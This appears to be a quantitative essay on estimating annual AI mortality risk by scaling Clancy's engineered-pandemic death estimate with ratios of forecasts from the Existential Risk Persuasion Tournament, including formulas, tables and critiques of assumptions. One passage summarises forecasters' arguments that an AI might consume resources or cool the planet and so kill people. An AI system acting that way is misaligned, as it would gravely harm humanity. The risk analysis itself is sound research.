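# Estimating AI mortality risk by scaling other catastrophic risks

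## What it means to scale one catastrophic risk to estimate another

Scaling a catastrophic risk is a way to estimate a danger that nobody can measure directly. An analyst takes a risk that already has an estimate (the anchor risk), such as the risk of dying in a pandemic that someone started with an engineered virus, and multiplies it by a number (the scaling factor) that expresses how much larger or smaller the unmeasured risk seems to be. The method is appealing for artificial intelligence (AI) because some decisions call for a figure for deaths from AI, and no statistical office can supply one.

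People usually need such an estimate when weighing a decision's harms against its benefits. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) examines whether faster science leaves people better off, given the biological weapons it may put within reach of small groups. He calculates a break-even value, the level of risk at which the harms of a decision equal its benefits. In his simplest version, a parent can delay the arrival of such weapons by a year by giving up a year of science. The delay reduces the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.125% through lower income and 0.261% through a shorter life. Going ahead exposes the child to an extra chance *d* of dying, which puts two lives at stake because a child who dies has no children. Setting 2*d* equal to 0.125% + 0.261% gives a *d* of roughly 0.2% a year. If the danger is smaller than that, the parent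 should let science proceed. His fuller models give slightly lower break-even values, between 0.12% and 0.15%.

Clancy counted only biological dangers. He left out AI partly because he was asking about academic science, and large laboratories outside it drive AI progress. Anyone who wants to add AI to his comparison, or to weigh its risk against faster economic growth, needs an estimate of that risk in the same unit as *d*.

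Death records cannot provide that figure. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger compared AI with lightning. Lightning deaths have a base rate, a frequency in past data, so last year's count helps predict this year's. Human extinction through AI has no base rate, and the count of zero so far is weak evidence because the worry is about systems more capable than those used so far.

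Direct guesses at the probability of AI doom vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and AI risk, calls choosing one "a daunting task" and cites estimates of about 10–25% from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and one below 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The highest of these figures is at least 2,500 times the lowest (own calculation), and none is a yearly risk of death.

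In his interview, Karger also demonstrated scaling with a question whose answer can be looked up. He asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and moved to one in 70,000. The answer is around one in 50,000, so she had in effect applied a scaling factor of 4.3 where the correct one was 6 (own calculation). With AI, nobody can look up the correct factor afterwards. Karger does not know whether reference figures improve guesses like hers on average or make them worse.

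### The formula

Stated generally, the calculation is:

**AI risk = scaling factor × anchor risk − baseline AI risk**

The anchor risk is the chance that a randomly chosen person dies of a given cause in one year, averaged over all scenarios, including the many in which nothing happens. It is an annual mortality risk, measured in per cent per year. The scaling factor has no unit and is usually the ratio of two expert forecasts. For example, if forecasters give AI a 6% chance of causing some event by a certain date and give the anchor a 2% chance, the factor is 3. Multiplying the anchor risk by this factor gives an annual mortality risk for AI.

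Baseline AI risk, also in per cent per year, is the AI risk that exists before, or without, the change under assessment. It is subtracted because anyone deciding about faster science should count only the deaths that faster science adds. The left-hand side is therefore *added* AI risk, and the anchor must be a total risk. If the anchor is already an increase over some earlier level, as Clancy's *d* is, the product is also an increase, and subtracting a baseline would remove the same deaths twice.

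The estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. The proportional assumption is that AI risk equals the anchor risk times the same constant at every severity and in every year. The zero-baseline assumption sets the last term to zero, so all estimated AI risk counts as added by the change.

### From a forecast for the century to deaths per year

Forecasters usually give the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100, which the analyst has to convert into an annual mortality risk in two steps.

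The first step turns a probability over many years into a yearly one. Suppose the chance of the event is the same number *q* every year. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which must equal 1 − *P*, where *P* is the forecast for the whole period. Solving for *q* gives:

***q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)**

A 10% chance over 50 years becomes 0.21% a year, close to the 0.20% that plain division gives. For large probabilities, dividing gives the wrong answer. A 90% chance over 50 years is 4.5% a year, not 1.8%.

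The formula can also convert an annual rate into a probability over a longer period. Bridget Williams, in a post with the Forecasting Research Institute on biological risks, reports that teams of forecasters most often put the historical rate of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams noted that this rate implies a chance of roughly 20–24% by 2100, which matches the formula's result for the 78 years from 2022.

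A constant rate is a strong assumption for a changing technology. When forecasts exist for more than one date, Clancy relaxes this assumption by calculating a separate rate for each interval. He takes the chance that no event has happened by the later date and divides it by the same chance for the earlier date, which gives the chance of getting through the years between without an event. For example, if the total risk were 1% by year 10 and 10% by year 50, the annual risk would be 0.10% in the first decade and 0.24% after it. Assuming a constant rate for all 50 years would give 0.21% a year and miss the increase.

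Converting forecasts to yearly rates can also change the scaling factor. The change is negligible for small probabilities, but not for the higher estimates of AI risk. Forecasts of 6% and 2% over 50 years have a ratio of 3, and their yearly rates have almost the same ratio. Forecasts of 60% and 20% over the same period also have a ratio of 3, but their yearly rates have a ratio of 4.1 (own calculation).

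The second step turns the probability of an event into expected mortality. For each severity band, the analyst multiplies the yearly probability by the share of people who die, then adds the results. Clancy uses four bands and assigns death shares of 0% to events that kill under 1% of humanity, 2% to those that kill between 1% and 10%, 20% to those that kill more than 10% but leave survivors, and 100% to extinction. The table applies his shares to invented probabilities.

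| Severity of the event | Yearly probability | Share of people who die | Contribution to annual mortality risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% of humanity | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |
| More than 10%, with survivors | 0.01% | 20% | 0.002% |
| Extinction | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% |
| Total | 0.111% | | 0.005% |

The chance of some such event is 0.111% a year, but the annual mortality risk is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. With eight billion people, that is 400,000 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year there would be none. The bands must not overlap, but forecasters usually estimate the chance that *more than* some share of humanity dies, so the analyst first subtracts the chance of each worse outcome from the chance of the outcome above it in the table.

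The shares are also judgements, since Clancy chose 2% and 20% himself. If events in the middle band killed 40% of humanity on average, the same forecasts would give a total of 0.007% in this example instead of 0.005%.

### Three readings of the same number

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the anchor risk is 0.01% a year, the scaling factor is 5 and baseline AI risk is zero. The product, 0.05% a year, is below the decision's break-even point of 0.2%, so on these figures the benefits outweigh the risk. How much weight that result deserves depends on what the analyst claims the 0.05% represents.

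She may offer the figure as a forecast, her best estimate of the AI risk. She then has to defend both inputs and the proportional assumption that connects them. If better evidence suggests 0.15%, her forecast was wrong, even though the decision stays the same.

An upper bound of 0.05% means that the true risk should not exceed 0.05%, given the stated premises. This requires the anchor to be at most 0.01% and the factor to be at most 5. A typical best guess is about as likely to be too low as too high, so the product of two best guesses is not an upper bound. Assuming a zero baseline helps, because subtracting nothing leaves the added risk as large as it can be, but it does not limit the product from which the baseline would be subtracted.

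In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies the factor to find where the decision changes, without making any claim about the true risk. Here the decision changes at a factor of 20, because the break-even value of 0.2% is 20 times the anchor's 0.01%. (If the anchor's own 0.01% counts against the same break-even value, a factor of 19 is enough.) Someone who thinks AI is less than 20 times as deadly as the anchor therefore has no reason to change the decision on account of AI, even if the factor of 5 was arbitrary. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a factor of 20 is plausible.

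### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Several of the calculations take their inputs from one exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Williams counts 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, in the institute's companion post on AI, reverses the two numbers, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so Williams's count must be right.

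The superforecasters had earned that label in earlier tournaments on geopolitical and economic questions. The organisers recruited the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Karger, who helped run the tournament, calls the experts "in many ways a convenience sample". Only 14 of them specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Williams expects these 14 to be more worried about catastrophe than biosecurity specialists in general.

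Participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other causes would bring about a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or extinction, meaning a fall of the human population below 5,000. They did so for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a selection of 45 shorter-run questions. The work went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
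2. Superforecasters conferred with superforecasters and experts with experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could revise once more.

Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage. The organisers hoped that argument would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports minimal convergence.

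The tournament's organisers feared that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it, might help people who wanted to do harm. They therefore put the questions about such pathogens in separate surveys before and after the tournament, with no discussion and no written reasons. Only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed the later survey. So dividing the tournament's AI forecast by its pathogen forecast at these severities means comparing answers that people debated for months with survey answers given without discussion.

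The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts with bonuses in 2024 and 2030, but a small prize payable in 2100 motivates nobody. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) had proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements, a method known as reciprocal scoring. For the long-range questions, participants therefore gave their own beliefs, unpaid, and then predicted what superforecasters and experts would answer, for which they could earn money. The published results rest mainly on the unpaid beliefs.

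Some evidence supports the method. Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public on questions that soon had answers. Those paid to match superforecasters did about as well as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people offered neither payment. It is unknown whether this holds for forecasts about 2100. In the tournament, people who predicted others well also tended to give lower risks, which might be a sign of better judgement. Hadshar points out that familiarity could also explain this, since superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts together.

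The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of tiny probabilities. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that, in the survey of the general public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible, though nobody had tested them. The ratio of two forecasts is unaffected only if the wording changes both by the same proportion.

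Nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet because their dates are decades away, and nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. The short-range forecasts were meant to provide an earlier test. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts scored almost equally well on them, though both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. A person's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of any long-run risk. The track record therefore gives no reason yet to prefer either group's long-range forecasts, and the next batch of questions does not resolve until 2030.

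## The known risk: Clancy's estimate of deaths from engineered pandemics

Clancy's figure for deaths from engineered pandemics is a natural choice of anchor risk because it is an annual mortality risk and he derived it to inform a decision. The decision was about his own work running the Innovation Policy programme at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Some people worried that the programme might do harm, because better peer review or easier immigration for scientists speeds up research in general, and a funder cannot limit the effect to harmless research. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Clancy gave the example of a cheap tool for engineering viruses arriving in year nine instead of year ten because science moved faster. If the harm from that extra year outweighed the benefits of faster science, the foundation could spend its money on something unrelated, such as farm animal welfare.

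### One year without science

Clancy compares a future in which research carries on as usual with one in which science stops for a year and then resumes. He adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive now and later in each future, and the difference is the value of one year of science.

Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person, so people start to feel the pause after 74 years. Income then grows by 0.75% instead of 1% for one year, and death rates fall more slowly.

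Clancy assumes the danger comes sooner, starting around 2038, when humanity enters a "time of perils" in which small groups or even individuals can use synthetic biology to kill enormous numbers of people. An engineered virus would cross borders within weeks or months, while a new medicine may take decades.

Pausing science delays the time of perils by one year but does not prevent it. Once it begins, everyone faces an extra chance *d* of dying each year, with no fixed end date. The futures with and without the pause differ by only one year of this added risk, so Clancy can weigh that small percentage against the small gains in income and lifespan from a year of science.

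The time of perils ends only when the world changes so much that past trends no longer help anyone judge a policy. Clancy calls this leaving the current "epistemic regime" and gives it a 2% chance each year. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that, and the rest covers extinction from causes other than AI and a major break in economic growth. In his main models, a pause in science doesn't affect the 2%, so whatever happens after the change is the same with or without a pause and cancels out of the comparison.

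### From pandemic forecasts to *d*

Clancy estimates *d* by adjusting forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, by each of three dates. Clancy starts from the median answers that superforecasters and biosecurity experts gave in the final round.

| Chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
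|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, original | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, adjusted | 0.25% | 1.52% | 4.16% |
| Biosecurity experts, original | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Biosecurity experts, adjusted | 1.26% | 9.06% | 14.62% |

Clancy wants to estimate the risk in a world that still resembles ours, so he adjusts the forecasts for the chance that AI transforms the world or humanity dies out first. A forecaster who expects AI to remake the world by 2060 may give a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 for that reason alone, even if she thinks engineered viruses are very dangerous. For each group, he adds the forecast of extinction from non-biological causes to the forecast that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in at least one year, which he treats as a sign of transformative AI. The sum by 2100 is 3.65% for superforecasters (0.9% plus 2.75%) and 30.1% for experts (5.1% plus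 25%). He spreads this probability over the 77 years from 2023, then divides each pandemic forecast by the chance that neither event has happened by the forecast's date. For the experts' 2100 forecast, he divides 10.25% by about 0.70.

This correction probably goes too far. Clancy assumes that a world which leaves the regime by 2100 has had no engineered pandemic, but one could strike in 2040, before AI transforms the economy in 2070. The error makes pandemics look more likely, which biases the result against science. The experts' figure also combines the AI specialists' growth forecast with the total extinction forecast from the tournament's experts as a whole.

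The next step is to find the jump in risk. Clancy supposes that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic stays at one level, *q*₀, until the time of perils begins in year *t*, and then moves at once to a higher level, *q*₁. The forecast for 2030 fixes *q*₀. The forecast for 2050, *P*, then fixes *q*₁ for any chosen starting year:

**(1 − *q*₀)^(*t* − 2023) × (1 − *q*₁)^(2050 − *t*) = 1 − *P***

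A later start spreads the same risk over fewer years, so the jump is larger. To be cautious, Clancy wanted a high *q*₁, but not one that depended heavily on the exact starting year. For superforecasters he chose 2038, when the yearly chance doubles from 0.04% to 0.08%. For experts he chose 2037, when the yearly chance rises from 0.18% to 0.53% according to his text, but to 0.58% according to the table that follows. The formula gives 0.53% (own calculation), but he uses 0.58% in every later step.

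A pandemic that kills "more than 1%" could kill anywhere from 80 million people to nearly everyone, so Clancy needs a distribution of severity. He takes it from the survey after the tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 0.85% and the chance of extinction at 0.01%. Experts put these chances at 4% and 1%. He adjusts these forecasts as he did the others, converts them into yearly probabilities, and applies his death shares.

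| Yearly probability of an engineered pandemic, by severity | Kills 1–10% | Kills over 10%, with survivors | Extinction | Annual mortality risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of people who die | 2% | 20% | 100% | |
| Superforecasters, before the time of perils | 0.03% | 0.0064% | 0% | 0.0020% |
| Superforecasters, during it | 0.07% | 0.0128% | 0.0002% | 0.0041% |
| Experts, before the time of perils | 0.16% | 0.0216% | 0% | 0.0075% |
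| Experts, during it | 0.49% | 0.0669% | 0.0228% | 0.0460% |

In the bottom row, for example, the three bands contribute 0.0098%, 0.0134% and 0.0228%, which add up to 0.0460%.

Only the increase in risk counts towards *d*. A pause in science would not change the risk from before the time of perils, and Clancy assumes that ordinary mortality trends already include it. Subtracting this baseline risk gives a *d* of 0.0021% for superforecasters and 0.0385% for experts. In a population of 8.05 billion, these rates imply about 170,000 and 3.1 million expected deaths a year (own calculation).

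Clancy compares both figures with Covid-19, which caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021. He equates the superforecasters' *d* with one extra pandemic year of that size every 48 years, and the experts' *d* with one every two and a half years. He rounds the 2021 death rate down to 0.1% in this calculation. At the unrounded rate of 0.126%, the intervals are 60 years and a little over three years (own calculation).

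### How much rests on each assumption

The discrepancy between 0.53% and 0.58% matters little. Using the lower rate but otherwise following Clancy's method reduces the experts' *d* from 0.0385% to 0.0365%, or by about 5% (own calculation).

His treatment of extinction matters more. Clancy assumes that nobody can yet engineer a virus that could wipe out humanity, and that this becomes possible only when the time of perils begins. Extinction risk therefore starts at zero, and all of it counts as an increase. Clancy chose this assumption because it strengthens the case for delay. Extinction accounts for 0.0228 of the 0.0385 percentage points in the experts' *d*. If the yearly chance of extinction were the same before and after 2037, their *d* would be about 0.016% (own calculation). The superforecasters' *d* would hardly change, because they give extinction such a small probability.

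Clancy's result does not depend on the death shares he chose. If every pandemic in the mildest band killed 10% of humanity, the band's maximum, and every pandemic in the middle band killed practically everyone, the experts' *d* would rise to 0.10% (own calculation). That is still below 0.12%, the lowest break-even value Clancy reports. Given the experts' forecasts and his decision to count events that kill under 1% of humanity as zero, *d* cannot be higher than 0.10%.

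The forecasts are the weaker part, and only 14 biosecurity experts contributed to them. More than four-fifths of the experts' *d* comes from events that kill over 10% of humanity (own calculation), so most of that figure depends on the seven who completed the later survey. There were more superforecasters, but their forecasts were not much more stable. Before the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.1%, ten times the later figure that Clancy uses.

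Forecasts also vary widely within each group. The experts' median forecast for 2100 would be near the 90th percentile among superforecasters, and at least two experts put the chance of a pandemic above 25%. Most changes in risk from one period to the next are much smaller than the spread of the forecasts. Clancy therefore calls the evidence for a time of perils weak and accepts that the forecasters may not expect one at all.

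The forecasts also don't show a lasting jump. The experts' adjusted numbers imply a 0.13% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic for 2050 to 2100, lower than their 0.18% for the 2020s. Clancy ignores this decline and applies the higher rate of 0.58% indefinitely. Continuing at that rate would mean a 32% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 (own calculation), more than double the experts' adjusted forecast of 14.6%. The excess is mainly in the mildest band, which adds least to *d*, and it again makes science look more dangerous.

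Clancy could not derive a *d* for the most worried experts. He tried forecasts of 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100, which imply yearly rates of 0.75%, then 0.34%, then 0.64%. These rates show no jump that a pause in science could delay. He suggests that such experts are better described as believing that the time of perils has already started, in which case a pause does not lower the danger and reduces health and income. Someone can therefore rate the total risk very high and still have no reason, in this framework, to slow science down. Because *d* measures an increase in risk, it is a poor guide to the overall level of risk.

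### The break-even values

For the parent choosing between a year of science and a year of safety, the break-even value was about 0.2%. Clancy's full models cover the whole population instead of the parent, and he quotes several results from them.

| Calculation | Break-even value of *d* |
|---|---|
| Parent's choice | 0.2% |
| Simple model, time of perils in 15 years | 0.1545% |
| Simple model, time of perils next year | 0.132% |
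| More realistic health model | 0.1315% |
| "Most preferred model", as he describes it early on | 0.12% |

In the simple model, which Clancy calls his baseline, the population grows at a constant rate and a pause in science permanently lowers that rate by a very small amount. He rounds the result, 0.1545%, to 0.16% in the text and 0.15% in the summary table. The more realistic model, which he says in his closing discussion that he prefers, fixes births at 130 million a year and lets medical gains shrink over time. The summary table lists its result as 0.13%, but near the start he attributes 0.12% to his preferred model, and he doesn't explain the difference. The 0.12% is the most cautious of the published figures.

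Changing the health model affects the benefits of science far more than the break-even value. Clancy compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With no time of perils, the dollar spent on science does 331 times as much good in the simple model and 69 times as much in the realistic one. The break-even value drops by only about 15%, because the benefit of a pause also shrinks. In the simple model, delaying the danger by a year leaves the population slightly larger forever. In the realistic model, the delay benefits only people alive when the danger begins, since everyone born later spends their whole life in the time of perils with or without the pause.

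The experts' *d* is roughly a fifth to a third of these values, and the superforecasters' *d* is at most one fifty-seventh of them (own calculation). With the experts' *d*, science still does 48 times as much good as the cash gift in the realistic model.

Clancy's forum post *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* (2024) summarises the first version, in which the break-even value was 0.2–0.5% and science did 220 times as much good as cash. The May 2024 revision replaced these figures and left a much smaller margin between the experts' *d* and the break-even value.

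### Extinction as a separate cost

The value of *d* includes the deaths of everyone alive at the time of an extinction, but not the loss of all later generations. Clancy handles that loss separately, and he calls it the "main crux" of whether to accelerate science. (Anyone who multiplies *d* to get a figure for AI makes the same omission.)

Clancy introduces a yearly chance of extinction during the time of perils, *d*ₓ, which is 0.00016% (one in 625,000) based on superforecasters' estimates and 0.02286% (one in 4,375) based on experts' estimates. An extra year of danger reduces expected value by roughly *d*ₓ times the value of everything that could happen after the current regime ends. Nobody knows that value, so Clancy again looks for the break-even point. He measures value in units of one year of wellbeing for everyone alive today.

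| | Simple model | Realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' *d*ₓ | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Experts' *d*ₓ | 472 years | 95 years |

With the experts' forecasts and the realistic model, a pause is the better choice for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than 95 years of the present world. Many people would value it more highly than that. The threshold is so low because a year of science in this model is worth only about 0.02 years, or eight days, of current world wellbeing (own calculation). A one-in-4,375 chance of losing several centuries of that wellbeing is a larger expected loss.

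For anyone who discounts the future, the superforecasters' threshold of about 19,000 years is much harder to reach than the experts' 95 years. Clancy calculates that if the population stayed constant and incomes grew by 1% a year, the discount rate would have to be as low as 0.05% a year to reach the superforecasters' threshold, while 1.4% would be low enough to reach the experts'. For comparison, the lowest long-run rate in the US government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis is 1.1%.

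Readers who commented on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* debated the use of such rates. One argued that even 1% a year makes a civilisation 10,000 years away practically worthless, which would mean our distant ancestors should have traded our existence for a slightly better meal. Others answered that discounting reflects how little anyone can know about effects so far ahead, and that people 10,000 years ago had no such choice. The first commenter also thought the high thresholds were easy to pass, because a population that spread into space might be hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. Another replied that this reasoning requires adding up wellbeing across all possible future people, which many philosophers and most of the public do not accept.

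This dispute matters for extinction but has little effect on the comparison between *d* and its break-even value, because the result has the same sign for every *d* in the forecasters' range.

### Superforecasters or experts

The experts' estimate of *d* is 18 times the superforecasters', and their estimate of extinction risk is 143 times as high. Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right, for three reasons.

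Clancy starts with how well people predicted each other's answers. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted best put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that people who understood their opponents' arguments found the lower risks more convincing. Besides the familiarity that Hadshar points to, the pattern could also arise because people with extreme opinions who expect others to partly share them will predict others' answers badly, whether or not their opinions are correct.

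Clancy also suspects that the experts are generally pessimistic, because participants who worried most about AI gave higher odds even of a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid impact (0.14% by 2100, against 0.01% among the least worried). The correlation alone is not enough to tell which group is mistaken. Clancy thinks it is the pessimists, because gloomy people may be drawn to studying catastrophes, whereas forecasting tournaments penalize people who are too optimistic. But tournaments give feedback only on events that happen often enough to score, so a forecaster could underestimate the risk of a once-in-500-years disaster throughout her career without losing points.

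Clancy's remaining evidence, which he describes as scant, is about the track records of experts and superforecasters. David Rhys Bernard (2023) asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true result. In a report led by Gary Ackerman (2014), futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up their estimates and got low, middle and high totals of 1.23, 2.75 and 5.4 expected attacks, compared with the one attack that apparently took place.

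He reads this as support for the lower estimates, but a single attack is weak evidence. If the correct expected number is 2.75 and attacks are independent, one or none would occur in about 24% of such decades. If it is 5.4, the chance is 3% (own calculation). The result therefore counts against the highest estimates but is compatible with the middle ones. Most biological attacks also kill few people, so we could learn little from even a good record here about pandemics that kill 80 million.

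Clancy concludes that the superforecasters are three times as likely to be right as the experts, and he therefore treats extinction as a secondary concern. But these odds do not justify using the superforecasters' threshold of 19,000 years, because a one-in-four chance that the experts are right contributes far more expected extinction risk than a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are. Weighting the two groups' estimates by his odds lowers the threshold in the realistic model to about 500 years (own calculation).

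Clancy has two more reasons for optimism. Even if the experts are right, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries already exist, in which case slowing science would not help, and a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing countermeasures. Multiplying these figures leaves a chance of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. If science has no effect on extinction in the cases he sets aside, the threshold rises again to about 1,800 years (own calculation), a tenth of what the superforecasters' forecasts alone would suggest. Clancy declined to do such a calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends that funders accelerate science and reduce biological risk as separate aims, and worry little about how the two interact.

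### Where AI enters the calculation

Clancy told 80,000 Hours that he chose biology because the life sciences make up a large part of science. He left out deaths from AI because academic science is not the main driver of AI. A pause in academic science would do little to delay AI, so the risk from AI would be much the same in both of the futures he compares.

AI still accounts for most of the model's 2% yearly chance that the current regime ends, which includes the possibility that AI causes human extinction. Clancy also expects AI to help small groups do laboratory work that now requires a trained team, which is one of his reasons for expecting a time of perils. But he leaves out any effect of science on the danger from AI itself. This omission is reasonable for a programme that funds academic research, but less so for a policy that would speed up technology in general. One reader of *Report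 on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* asked him why he had not focused on AI, given that the tournament's participants rated it a greater risk than engineered pathogens.

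## The factor: how forecasters rated AI against engineered pandemics

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered deaths from both AI and engineered pathogens, so an analyst can divide one set of forecasts by the other to get a scaling factor. Hadshar reports the AI forecasts from the final round. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the chance of extinction through AI at 0.38%. The AI experts' medians were 12% for catastrophe (30 people) and 3% for extinction (29 people). The matching pathogen forecasts come from the survey after the tournament, and the table uses the values Clancy used to derive *d*.

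| By 2100 | AI | Engineered pathogens | Ratio (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.85% | 2.5 |
| Catastrophe, experts | 12% | 4% | 3.0 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| Extinction, experts | 3% | 1% | 3.0 |
| Expected share of humanity killed, superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.178% | 4.1 |
| Expected share of humanity killed, experts | 4.8% | 1.6% | 3.0 |

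The last two rows apply Clancy's death shares, 20% for a catastrophe with survivors and 100% for extinction. Superforecasters, for example, gave AI a 1.75% chance of causing a catastrophe with survivors (2.13% minus 0.38%). 20% of that is 0.35%, and adding the 0.38% for extinction gives 0.73%.

All the ratios use participants' original forecasts. Clancy's adjusted pathogen forecasts would be the wrong denominator because they apply only if AI has not transformed the world, whereas the AI forecasts cover both cases.

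The Forecasting Research Institute's own figures for pathogens differ slightly from Clancy's. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (XPT is the tournament's acronym), Williams gives the chance of an engineered catastrophe as 0.8% for superforecasters and 3% for biosecurity experts. Clancy gives 0.85% and 4%, citing the tournament's main report, and neither source explains the gap. With Williams's figures, the experts' ratio for catastrophe is 4 instead of 3, and their ratio of expected deaths is 3.4 (own calculation). The median of seven experts' answers is one person's answer, so a discrepancy of this size can easily arise.

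The forecasts support a factor above 1 for the century. Williams notes that every group in the tournament, including experts in neither field, thought biology less likely than AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Among superforecasters, though, the margin for catastrophe is narrow. They gave a 1% chance to a catastrophe from natural pathogens and 0.8% to one from engineered pathogens, which makes AI only 1.2 times as likely as all pathogens together to cause one (own calculation).

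### Why one factor cannot serve every severity

The superforecasters' factor rises from 2.5 for catastrophe to 38 for extinction because they think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than an engineered pandemic to end in extinction. Dividing their extinction forecasts by their catastrophe forecasts gives an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe kills practically everyone, against 1.2% for an engineered pandemic (own calculation). The experts' forecasts imply 25% for both.

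The teams' written arguments, which Hadshar summarises, help to explain the superforecasters' view of AI. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing the millions of people who live in remote places. Others answered that an AI might use up resources people need to survive, or cool the planet to suit its own purposes, either of which could kill people in remote places without the AI having to find them. A virus, by contrast, has to reach its victims and be both lethal and contagious, and the participants disagreed about how hard such a virus is to make.

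The factor for deaths is a weighted average of the factors at each severity:

**factor for deaths = sum over severity bands of (band's share of the anchor's deaths × ratio of probabilities in that band)**

For superforecasters, catastrophes with survivors account for 94.4% of expected deaths from engineered pathogens, and the ratio of AI's probability to that of engineered pathogens is 2.08 for these events. Extinction accounts for the other 5.6%, with a ratio of 38. Multiplying each ratio by its share of deaths gives 1.97 and 2.13, which add up to a factor of 4.1 (own calculation). So more than half of the factor comes from extinction, the rarest event and the one forecasters know least about.

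Expected deaths and extinction risk need separate factors. Multiplying the superforecasters' expected pandemic deaths by 38, the extinction factor, gives nine times as many AI deaths as their own AI forecasts imply. Multiplying their 0.01% chance of extinction from engineered pandemics by 4.1, the factor for expected deaths, gives 0.041%, about a ninth of the 0.38% they gave for AI (own calculation). The second mistake matters in Clancy's framework, which counts the harm from extinction separately and gives it a separate threshold.

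The experts' factor of 3 looks more reliable because it is the same in both bands, so the factor for deaths is also 3 whether a catastrophe with survivors kills 10% of humanity or 90%. This match may be only a coincidence of round numbers, and it disappears with Williams's 3%. The superforecasters' factor for deaths depends on the share killed even with Clancy's inputs. It is 5.9 if a catastrophe with survivors kills 10% of people and 3.1 if it kills 40% (own calculation).

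These figures also assume that AI and pandemic catastrophes with survivors kill the same share of people, 20%, which Clancy chose with pandemics in mind. If such an AI catastrophe killed 40% and a pandemic still killed 20%, the factors would be 6.1 for superforecasters and 4.1 for experts (own calculation).

Clancy's *d* includes pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity, but the AI forecasts only cover disasters that kill at least 10%. Multiplying *d* by 4.1 therefore requires an assumption about smaller AI disasters, for which there are no forecasts. If no AI disaster killed between 1% and 10% of humanity, the factors for total deaths would be 3.0 for superforecasters and 2.8 for experts (own calculation).

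### The factor also changes over time

The proportional assumption requires the same constant in every year, but the forecasts for earlier dates contradict it. The next table shows the share of each risk up to 2100 that falls before 2030 and before 2050 (own calculation). The pathogen rows are for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, because the survey on deadlier pandemics included forecasts only for 2100.

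| Share of the risk by 2100 that falls before | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 34% |
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | 6% | 38% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 3% | 42% |
| Engineered pandemic, biosecurity experts | 12% | 78% |

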